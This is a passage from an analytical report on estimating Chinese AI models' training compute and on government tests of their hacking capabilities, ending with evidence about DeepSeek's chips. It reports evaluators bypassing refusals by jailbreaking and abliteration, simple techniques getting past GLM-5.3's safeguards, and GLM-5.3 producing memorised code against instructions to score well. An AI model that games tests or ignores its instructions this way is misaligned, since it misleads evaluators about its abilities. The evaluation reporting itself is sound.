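For each token, the forward pass multiplies by each active parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation* prefers this method to the hardware formula when both are possible, because the analyst doesn't have to guess what share of their peak speed the chips reached. The method is still approximate because it leaves out some of the work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other, and any steps that the developer had to repeat.

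Total parameter count, which developers usually advertise, is a poor guide to training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, about a quarter of the 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Llama uses all its parameters for every token, while V4-Pro uses only 49 billion. The rule gives 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Llama and 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> for V4-Pro, even though DeepSeek trained on more than twice as many tokens.

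### Checking DeepSeek-V3

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek disclosed enough to estimate one training run by both methods. V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at full speed on 16-bit numbers those hours would give:

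2.788 × 10<sup>6</sup> hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.894 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second ≈ 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 33% of peak, which is plausible because large runs typically reach 30–50%. The 14.8 trillion tokens were used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the hours, so that stage alone ran at about 35% of peak.

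Apertus, a Swiss public model, and Olmo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, are less secretive projects that are useful for comparison. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the tokens and chip-hours for both. Neither model is a mixture of experts, so each uses all its parameters for every token.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours | FLOP by the rule | Share of 16-bit peak |
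|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.664 million (H800) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million (H200) | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 29% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | about 1.4 million (H100) | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 24% |

The hours for the other two may include more than pre-training, which would make their shares look low. Either way, DeepSeek's claimed efficiency is good but not extraordinary.

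The check on DeepSeek's reported token count is looser than it looks, because DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles about twice as fast. DeepSeek's chips reached only about 17% of that higher peak speed. DeepSeek could therefore have trained on twice the reported number of tokens in the same hours and still have stayed within the normal range for 8-bit work.

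The arithmetic shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. Anyone can confirm the 37 billion active parameters from the weights, but the token and hour counts come only from DeepSeek. The check would have exposed a claim of 400,000 H800 hours as false, because 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 460,000 hours even at 8-bit peak speed. It would not detect a developer that understated both tokens and hours in proportion.

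The check also can't show which chips were used. The arithmetic would come out the same if DeepSeek had used H100s, which American rules barred the company from buying, so the check is of limited use in the dispute over what hardware DeepSeek owned.

The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is the 2.788 million hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2. DeepSeek said this figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. It also excludes the cost of developing the R1 reasoning model that DeepSeek used to help train V3. The figure therefore isn't comparable to another company's whole research budget, though some readers compared the two.

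### What developers disclose in late 2026

Chinese developers have released much larger models since V3, but most have published less about how they trained them. The table applies the rule where figures are available. For K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, it substitutes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's token count of 33 trillion.

| Model | Published | Total / active parameters | Tokens | Chips and hours | Weights | Training compute |
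|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion / 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 H800s, 2.788 million hours | Open | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | Not disclosed | Open | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 33 trillion | Not in the training chapters | Open | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
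| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Not in the launch post | Not in the launch post | Open | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, if 33 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Promised at launch | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, if 33 trillion tokens |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion / not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Closed | No direct estimate |

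*Kimi K2* (2025) gives the active parameters and the tokens, which is enough to apply the rule but not to check the result against chip-hours. The same is true of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes the model's design and training settings in great detail but gives no chip count, hours or cost in its chapters on infrastructure and pre-training. DeepSeek tested one piece of software on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, but the results it reports are speedups for running models, so they don't show which chips trained V4.

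Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), also omits the number of training tokens. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a detailed commentary on the 47-page report that followed, covers K3's structure and training system but doesn't mention tokens or chip-hours. If Moonshot trained K3 on 15 to 50 trillion tokens, the rule gives between 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Moonshot also says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did. Outsiders can't easily verify that, but if it's right, comparing raw FLOP would understate K3's progress.

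In its launch post, Moonshot reports testing K3's skill at writing chip software on an Nvidia H200. It ran the test in the same month that the head of BIS told Congress that very few H200s had reached China. The test needs only a chip or two, which Moonshot could have rented abroad, so it isn't evidence of smuggling or of how Moonshot trained K3. An investigator could still compare this detail with sales and rental records.

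American developers have also become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most compute-intensive systems. In that respect, a foreign analyst can still learn more about K3 than about its leading American rivals.

Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute by how much the developer disclosed. It expects 90% of well-documented estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, 90% of middling ones within a factor of 10, and 90% of speculative ones within a factor of 31. For a speculative estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the range is about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so an analyst couldn't say whether the run exceeded the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

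When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can use the model's test scores to estimate the compute used to train it. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off how much a new model would have needed to score as well. This works best when the models are similar. A developer that trained its model on Claude's answers could get a high score with much less compute, and the estimate would be too high. The method also needs a steady supply of models with known compute, and developers are publishing fewer of those figures.

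### Computation that papers leave out

A technical report describes the training run that worked. Developers rarely report how many runs they abandoned, and a failed run leaves no weights for anyone to examine. Even a successful run can include wasted work. DeepSeek trained V3 without going back to an earlier saved copy of the model, but it had to do so while training V4, and the tokens reported for V4 may not include the repeated steps.

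Reinforcement learning is a larger gap, and probably a growing one. Developers usually don't disclose how much compute this stage used, but *DeepSeek R1* was an exception. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed account that put the compute cost at about $294,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that would be 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total.

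That proportion may be badly out of date. Moonshot trained nine teacher models for K3, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes 6. If each sandbox session produced 10,000 tokens and Moonshot then trained a model of K3's size on all of them, the total would be about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 2% of the pre-training figure in the table. With a million tokens per session, it would be 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, twice the pre-training figure. We can't tell from the number of sandboxes alone which estimate is closer.

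Developers also keep whole models private. To make V4, DeepSeek first trained separate models that specialized in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used them to train the version it released. The specialized models may be better in their own fields than the public model.

Developers sometimes say openly that they have held back capabilities. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, a report in the Global Times, writes that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and will offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. Anyone who downloads M4 will therefore examine a weaker system than the one those institutions use.

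Military models are the least likely to be released publicly. A military unit can also download an open-weight model and adapt it on its own machines without telling anyone. The army-linked researcher in Anthropic's September report may have been using such a copy on an internal network.

### Reasons to understate or overstate

A developer that reports a small training run looks efficient, which appeals to customers and investors. Journalists often reinforce that impression. In November 2025 SiliconANGLE (2025) compared Moonshot's low cost figures with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spend, and took them as a sign of a race towards cheaper AI. The same article gave R1's size as 673 million parameters, about a thousandth of the real figure. Anyone could correct that error using the published weights, but people outside Moonshot had no similar way to check its cost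 figures.

Understating compute can also hide chips that a developer wasn't supposed to have. Developers had more reasons to keep quiet about hardware and data in 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. A developer that named its overseas data centre could cause the operator to lose its chip supply, and one that described distilling an American model would be admitting that it had broken that company's terms. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), the restrictions were already delaying releases such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

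Companies also have incentives to overstate their figures. A company raising money may want to appear to have plenty of computing power, and one seeking officials' favor may want to exaggerate its use of Chinese chips. Total parameter counts are tempting to advertise. Moonshot accurately described K3 as the first open model in the three-trillion class, but total parameters are a poor guide to compute when more than 96% of them are idle for any given token.

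The developers are more candid about claims that customers can check. DeepSeek wrote that V4's reasoning trailed the best models by roughly three to six months, and Moonshot admitted that K3 was behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. That's a reason to trust their published test scores somewhat more than their token counts or costs, which customers can't check.

### When a developer stops publishing weights

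Alibaba had been one of the most reliable publishers of open models. In August it promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within about a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Three months later it kept the weights of its next flagship closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

An analyst can still roughly estimate Qwen4-Max's training compute. In the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models with published active parameter counts, 3% to 5.5% of parameters are active. Applying that range to Qwen4-Max's 2.4 trillion total parameters gives 73 to 132 billion active parameters. Training on 15 to 50 trillion tokens would then take between 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is a sixfold range, and it depends on a parameter total that outsiders can no longer verify by opening the model file.

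Moonshot published K3's weights in full, so Alibaba's decision doesn't prove that Chinese developers in general are becoming less open. But DeepSeek and MiniMax have started delaying the release of their weights, citing safety, and DeepSeek's new policy sets stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models.

The Chinese government could do more than any one company to change what gets published. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a July speech but also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. In October the government proposed new export controls on AI. A Straits Times columnist, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), read the proposal as a sign that the government wants the power to stop open releases but isn't using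 it yet.

Outsiders can question a closed model through the developer's website or paid service and measure its answers, but they can't be sure what is answering. The developer may change the model without notice, add filters, or pass requests on to another developer's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did with Claude. A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights knows that every test is of the same model.

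## Testing published models for dangerous capabilities

Shipment records, site visits and billing data can show how much computing power a developer had. To learn what its model can do, somebody has to test it on tasks. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model can break into a company's network by letting it attack a simulated one. The result doesn't depend on where the developer got its chips or whether its technical report is accurate. Of the four sources, only published models allow such tests.

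Two government institutes have published much of this testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, belongs to the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government.

### One evaluation, from download to score

Zhipu released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how the institute tested it.

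CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Zhipu's paid service. To check that it had set the model up properly, it reproduced Zhipu's published results on two tests.

A model that refuses a task can look less capable than it is. Evaluators can get around refusals with prompts (jailbreaking) or remove them by altering the model's weights (abliteration). CAISI tested no abliterated models, but it switched off the American models' external safety filters so that it could compare what the models can do rather than what their developers allow. Workarounds were hardly necessary for GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious questions but none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step.

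The main cyber test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 stages it reaches, from causing a crash to running its own code on the target. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

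CAISI also gave the models ordinary work, including PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers are unlikely to have trained on the test's answers because it is private. The school mathematics tests were almost uninformative because every model scored at least 95%.

CAISI's biology test measured how willing models were to answer sensitive questions more than how well they could answer them. CAISI recorded how often and in how much detail the models answered but didn't check whether the answers were right, so the test can't show whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

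### Scores for Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, according to GovCon Exec's *NIST Review*. The American models did better. In the NIST announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". Later that year CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had improved on earlier open-weight models but was still behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering.

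The newer tests are harder and show more. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with hacking puzzles as well as general tests. UK AISI and CAISI worked together on Kimi K3 and describe the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) adds the American average. For Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports figures from Anthropic and from Irregular, an AI security company.

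| Model | Tester | Task | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CAISI, April 2026 | Hacking puzzles | 32% (partly estimated) | Claude Opus 4.6: 46%; GPT-5.5: 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | Mythos Preview: 65.6%; GPT-5.5: 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | ExploitBench | 32.2% | Top models' average: 76.2% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | 32-step network attack | Step 17 on average | Top models' average: step 28.5 |
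| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Working attacks on software flaws | 12% of attempts | Mythos: 14% |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, October 2026 | Multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 completed | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

The network attack takes place on a simulated company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while two of the best American models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. But no defenders were watching the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

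K3 never reached the most serious stage of ExploitBench, running its own code on the target, on any of the 41 flaws. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average. This difference is more informative than the overall score because taking over a machine is much more serious than crashing a browser.

The institutes published these results four days before Moonshot was due to release K3's weights, so they presumably tested a hosted copy. They say the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Moonshot's service could have passed the tests to Claude, as Anthropic says it did with some customers' requests, but this seems unlikely because K3 scored far below the leading American models.

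GLM-5.3 came much closer to the American models than K3 had. In September CAISI described it as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but CAISI's assessment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic also has little commercial reason to exaggerate how close a cheaper rival has come.

### From scores to months

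UK AISI estimates how far behind a model is by finding an earlier American model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

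CAISI's method combines many tests. It borrows a technique from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time from who answered what. On CAISI's scale, 400 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(difficulty − ability) ÷ 400</sup>)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 for ability and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4-Pro would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. CAISI then plots ability against release date, draws a straight line through the American models that beat all their predecessors, and does the same for the Chinese ones. The lag is the time since the American line was at the level the Chinese models have just reached. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put its lag at about eight months.

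| Estimate | Model | Type of ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |

The figure in the second row is calculated from release dates, because CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The four-month figure for GLM-5.3 is the latest official one and applies only to hacking. It fits Anthropic's test, since Mythos Preview came out in April and GLM-5.3 in August.

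Other estimates of the lag are wider. The Chinese site Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) carries a translation of a CNAS report that puts it at three to twelve months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips and distillation. American companies have released stronger models since August, so the open-weight GLM-5.3 is further behind now than it was at release.

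A lag in months is a poor measure of how much better the leading models are. V4-Pro was about 200 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and 460 behind GPT-5.5, released in April. This means the odds of solving a task were about three times as high for Opus 4.6 as for V4-Pro, and about fourteen times as high for GPT-5.5. Even if Chinese developers always needed eight months to catch up, the difference in ability would rise and fall with the pace of American progress.

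Percentages can mislead as well. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. Going from 50% to 53%, at the middle of CAISI's scale, raises the odds of success by about an eighth, while going from 96% to 99% multiplies them by about four. A 3% gap on an easy test may therefore mean a large difference. On the school mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 was within a point or two of Mythos Preview or ahead of it.

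### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Evaluators spend limited time and money on each model, and a determined user can spend more. UK AISI says its setup probably understated the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, because it didn't tune its tools to them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu recommended. GLM-5.2 also scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint test published two weeks later, a difference of almost three times the reported margin of error.

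An attacker can also try repeatedly. If K3 completes the network attack once in ten attempts and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's prices and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so repeated attempts needn't cost much. Unlike the simulated company, a real one might notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out.

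Further training is the biggest reason for caution. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and credited all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic practice environments. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's. CAISI's July score for GLM-5.2 was correct but a poor guide to what the same base model could do by August. Anyone with the weights, the money and enough skill could try similar training.

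Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Researchers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In the transcripts they reviewed, memorised code contributed to about 80% of successful runs, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change without being good at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out memorised code even when told not to. Irregular has seen memorisation in closed American models too. So a score on well-known software may overstate how well a model would do on a company's private code, even if it understates what the model could do after more training.

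The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A standard test can't rule out that a model behaves differently in situations the evaluator never tried. Having the weights helps because testers can run the model as often as they like, but they can't try every situation.

Results also arrive late. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, about a month after the launch and almost three weeks after Zhipu published the weights. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. That would warn defenders sooner, but a government still couldn't prevent the release, and as UK AISI points out, nobody can recall the copies.

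The tests also leave out unpublished models, such as MiniMax's stronger version of M4, so they give only a lower bound on what China's developers can do.

### Danger that does not track compute

The GLM models also show that hacking ability only loosely follows training compute. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so estimating their training compute from parameters and tokens gives the same result for both. The new hacking ability came from later reinforcement learning, which that estimate leaves out.

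K3 is a far bigger model than GLM-5.3, with 104 billion active parameters. If GLM-5.3 has the same proportion of active parameters as the other large Chinese models, it uses between 21 and 39 billion. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, GLM-5.3's main training run would have taken at most about two fifths of K3's compute. Yet CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 above every earlier open-weight model for cyber tasks, including K3.

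The link is weaker still for specialised biology models. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and changed the field, took about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train, about a thirtieth of the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models. Running at 35% of peak, 100 H200s could do AlphaFold 2's training computation in a day.

Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California published in 2025, is at the large end. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, so the same rule gives about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is 22 times the biological threshold and less than a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants because they worried about misuse. A developer who included those genomes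 would use almost the same compute and end up with a more worrying model.

Some dangerous uses of AI need very little compute. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, wanted to show how their own software could be misused, so they changed it to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours on an ordinary company server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them, which would have been much harder than designing them.

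Standard tests don't transfer well to models that write DNA sequences. Evaluators can give a chatbot a virology exam, and CNAS cites one on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% against a human average of 22.6%. That score is worrying for a model from early 2025, although answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. A model that writes DNA sequences can't answer exam questions, so somebody has to make its designs in a laboratory to learn whether they work, which is slow and may be dangerous.

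The measure that ultimately matters is uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift. The usual approach is to give similar groups of people the same task, let only some groups use the model, and compare the results. These trials take much longer than benchmarks, so their results are even less likely to be ready when a new Chinese model appears.

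### Tests by Chinese developers and institutes

Chinese developers publish many capability scores but much less about safeguards. For GLM-5.2, Zhipu reported no results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to attackers who try to take control of an AI agent. It said more about GLM-5.3. Zhipu, Tsinghua and Nankai universities, and several Chinese security companies used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu called more than 1,000 of them critical or high.

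Such a list is good evidence of ability, because the companies whose software is affected can check each flaw. It doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help a criminal. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety tests and strengthen the model's defences. Anthropic's report on the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), then found that simple techniques still got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Irregular, which unlike Anthropic doesn't sell a rival model, reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks.

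Developers' capability scores are more reliable, but the developers choose the tests. V4-Pro was level with American models about two months old by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI, which had committed to its tests before seeing any results, put the lag at eight months. CAISI reproduced the one DeepSeek score it checked, so DeepSeek's individual scores may all be right.

Scoring rules can also inflate a model's score. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. According to its notes on *GLM-5.3* (2026), it evaluated each task across three "revisions" and credited the model with everything it achieved in any of them. If a model reached some stage 30% of the time, and the three results were independent, it would get credit for that stage 66% of the time. The effect seems modest here. Zhipu says the new score is more than double GLM-5.2's, so GLM-5.2 scored below 27.2% on Zhipu's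 scoring, not far from the 21.4% and 24% that outside evaluators measured. The Japanese institute also found a doubling, which supports Zhipu's claim.

Chinese institutes also run tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to the ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register, so foreign governments couldn't learn much from good results about the developers who stayed away. CAICT could still be valuable to those governments because it can ask Chinese companies about unpublished models.

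Foreign testers may soon have fewer models to work with. In October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. If officials apply the rules to open weights, Zhipu might not be allowed to publish a successor to GLM-5.3 with the same abilities, which would keep the model from CAISI as well as from criminals.

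## DeepSeek: what each source showed, and when

DeepSeek is a good test of the four sources because it publishes more about its models than most developers do, and because US officials, members of Congress and journalists have all tried to find out which chips it uses.

### Sales records before January 2025

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Those chips had probably been in China for more than a year, because BIS restricted the H800 in autumn 2023. Until then nobody needed a licence to sell H800s to DeepSeek. The seller would have had invoices, but BIS would have had no licence application, and Nvidia would have reported the sale only as part of its total for China.

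Congress doesn't seem to have had those invoices even after V3 came out. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, released by the House Select Committee on China (2025) on 16 April 2025, took its figure for DeepSeek's chips from other people's reporting. The committee then wrote to Nvidia to ask about its sales to China and Southeast Asia. BIS or the intelligence agencies may have known more.

Nine months later, the House Select Committee on China (2026) described some of Nvidia's files in a letter to the Commerce Secretary dated 28 January 2026. It reported that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer, which it appeared to be, since it was on no American blacklist. One internal record put V3's training at 2.788 million H800 hours. The sentence the committee quotes appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's paper,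 so Nvidia's staff had probably copied it rather than confirmed the figure independently. The letter doesn't give the number of chips that DeepSeek bought.

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, used the case to question the H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that the Chinese military won't use the chips. Nvidia's engineers had worked with DeepSeek but hadn't foreseen that Chinese military bodies would adopt its models. His criticism of the certificates is fair, but the case is weaker evidence against DeepSeek, because a military hospital can download open weights without asking the developer.

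### Two thousand chips or sixty thousand

People who disagree about DeepSeek's chips are often counting different things. DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 is the number of chips it used for one training run. In January 2025 the head of another AI start-up claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a June 2025 Reuters story carried by NDTV, cites three people who said DeepSeek did have H100s, bought after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Nvidia replied that its review pointed to "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The House committee's figure of over 60,000 covers Nvidia chips of all kinds, only some of them under export control.

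DeepSeek could have truthfully reported training V3 on 2,048 chips while owning 60,000. The training would have taken about 57 days on 2,048 H800s and could have taken two days on 60,000. But the size of the stock greatly affects what DeepSeek could build next. In 90 days at 35% of peak, 2,048 H800s can perform about 5.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 60,000 can perform 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The second figure is too high if the stock includes slower chips.

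A criminal case in Singapore came closest to tying a shipment to DeepSeek, though the link still rests on local media reports. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, and local media connected the case to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes police raids at 22 locations and a shell company, Luxuriate Your Life, that posed as the final user of Dell and Super Micro servers.

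### What unnamed officials said

In the June 2025 story, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. The official also said that DeepSeek had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, and was trying to get remote access to American chips in data centres there. The official declined to say whether the evasion had worked. Renting chips abroad was generally legal at the time, so trying to get remote access would not have been an offence.

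The same official said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to Chinese military research institutes and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military and defence procurement records. Reuters couldn't verify the records. DeepSeek didn't answer questions about its chips or the shell companies.

The next allegation concerned Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. The United States has never allowed Blackwell chips into China. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Smugglers had reportedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where the sale was legal, then dismantled the servers and brought them to China in pieces. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The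 Information Says* (2025) adds that they dismantled the servers after companies that develop server equipment had inspected the sites. If so, a BIS officer who visited at the time of those inspections would also have seen nothing wrong.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" and received no tips about them. Huang's admission to the Senate a year later makes that reply less persuasive but confirms nothing about DeepSeek.

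In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its own data centre in Inner Mongolia. Arab News, which carried the story, reports that the official wouldn't say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips and, according to Virginia Business, that it would publicly credit Huawei's chips instead.

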